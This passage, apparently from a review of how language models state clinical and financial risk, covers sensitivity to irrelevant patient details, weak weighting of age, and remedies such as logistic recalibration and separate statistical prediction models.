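Medically irrelevant facts can also change a model's stated risk. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 psychiatric patients with 15 relevant features each, including age and diagnosis. They added details such as eye colour, pet preference and favourite season, five at a time up to 50, and asked four models for the risk that the patient would need to go to hospital. Four prompt wordings and five repeats made 44,000 runs in total.

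The gap between a patient's average risk with and without the added details grew significantly as the details accumulated under all four wordings for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Panda and colleagues also report that the first five details caused the largest change, but this result is less certain. They measure the absolute difference from the answers without added details, so the measure starts at zero and chance variation between runs is enough to make it positive. If single answers varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, the averages of two sets of five runs would typically differ by about 2 points even if the details had no effect. The difference kept growing as more details were added, which is better evidence that the details affect the answers.

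The models also explained their scores by giving each feature a weight. Liking vegetables (−0.2) and drinking coffee (−0.1) often got weights similar to that of age. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect how the models reached their scores.

Such shifts can hide a small effect of age. The invented risk curve rises by 0.8 points from 74 to 75. Suppose irrelevant details typically move each patient's stated risk by 3 points. Even if the patients were medically identical, a researcher who compares different patients aged 74 and 75 would need more than 110 at each age to make the rise twice its standard error. An age sweep avoids most of this noise, but it should still include several versions of each note with different irrelevant details, since a model may respond to age differently in each.

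A model can also give age little weight when another fact strongly influences its answer. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models for investment advice for 1,000 invented clients. For most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in a formula that predicted the advice. Age had only a secondary influence, although it should affect how someone invests. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly.

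### Recalibration on local data

A hospital can correct a model's scores with its own records. Zhan and colleagues found that zero-shot Qwen3 8B predicted death within 90 days for 69% of patients with one prompt wording and 36% with another, although only 16% died. With the better wording, its predictions were correct for 75.1% of patients, while predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 83.6%. Accuracy rose to 86.5% when the researchers chose a new threshold for each type of cancer, based on separate patients with known outcomes.

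A new threshold changes decisions but does not turn the scores into probabilities. Logistic recalibration does this by fitting two numbers, a and b, to local outcomes:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the score

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a score of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. If the intercept a and slope b estimated from local data were −1.5 and 0.8, the corrected log-odds would be −1.5 + 0.8 × (−0.85) = −2.18, a risk of 10%.

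This correction keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it does not remove dips in the age curve. If a model gives a higher score at 73 than at 74, the corrected risk is still higher at 73. The correction also cannot separate patients for whom the model stated the same risk, such as 10%.

Retraining the model can have a larger effect. Jang and colleagues trained models to argue for each outcome and then answer immediately, without first writing a verdict. Across five datasets, the average calibration error was 82.8% lower than with the best other method based on a language model. *CURA* instead fine-tunes clinical models so that their uncertainty matches how often they are wrong and how common the outcome is among similar patients. Both methods need labelled cases and access to the model's parameters, which most commercial services don't offer.

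### A separate model for the prediction

Another remedy is to use the language model only to extract facts and to leave the prediction to a statistical model. The Providence results directly support this. A language model had extracted the patients' data from doctors' notes, and the forest learned from these values. GPT-5.6-Sol received the same extracted facts, but the forest ranked patients better for all five cancers, so the difference must come from the prediction step. The forest was poorly calibrated for four of the five cancers, so such a model still needs checking.

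The developers of a statistical model can also require the risk to rise with age and can inspect the whole curve.

The language model can still distort the result if it explains the risk in words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models the probabilities from a separate prediction model and asked them to choose a verbal description for each. The words matched the size of the probabilities poorly, even when the prompt included summary statistics. Showing the patient's risk as the original figure avoids this error.
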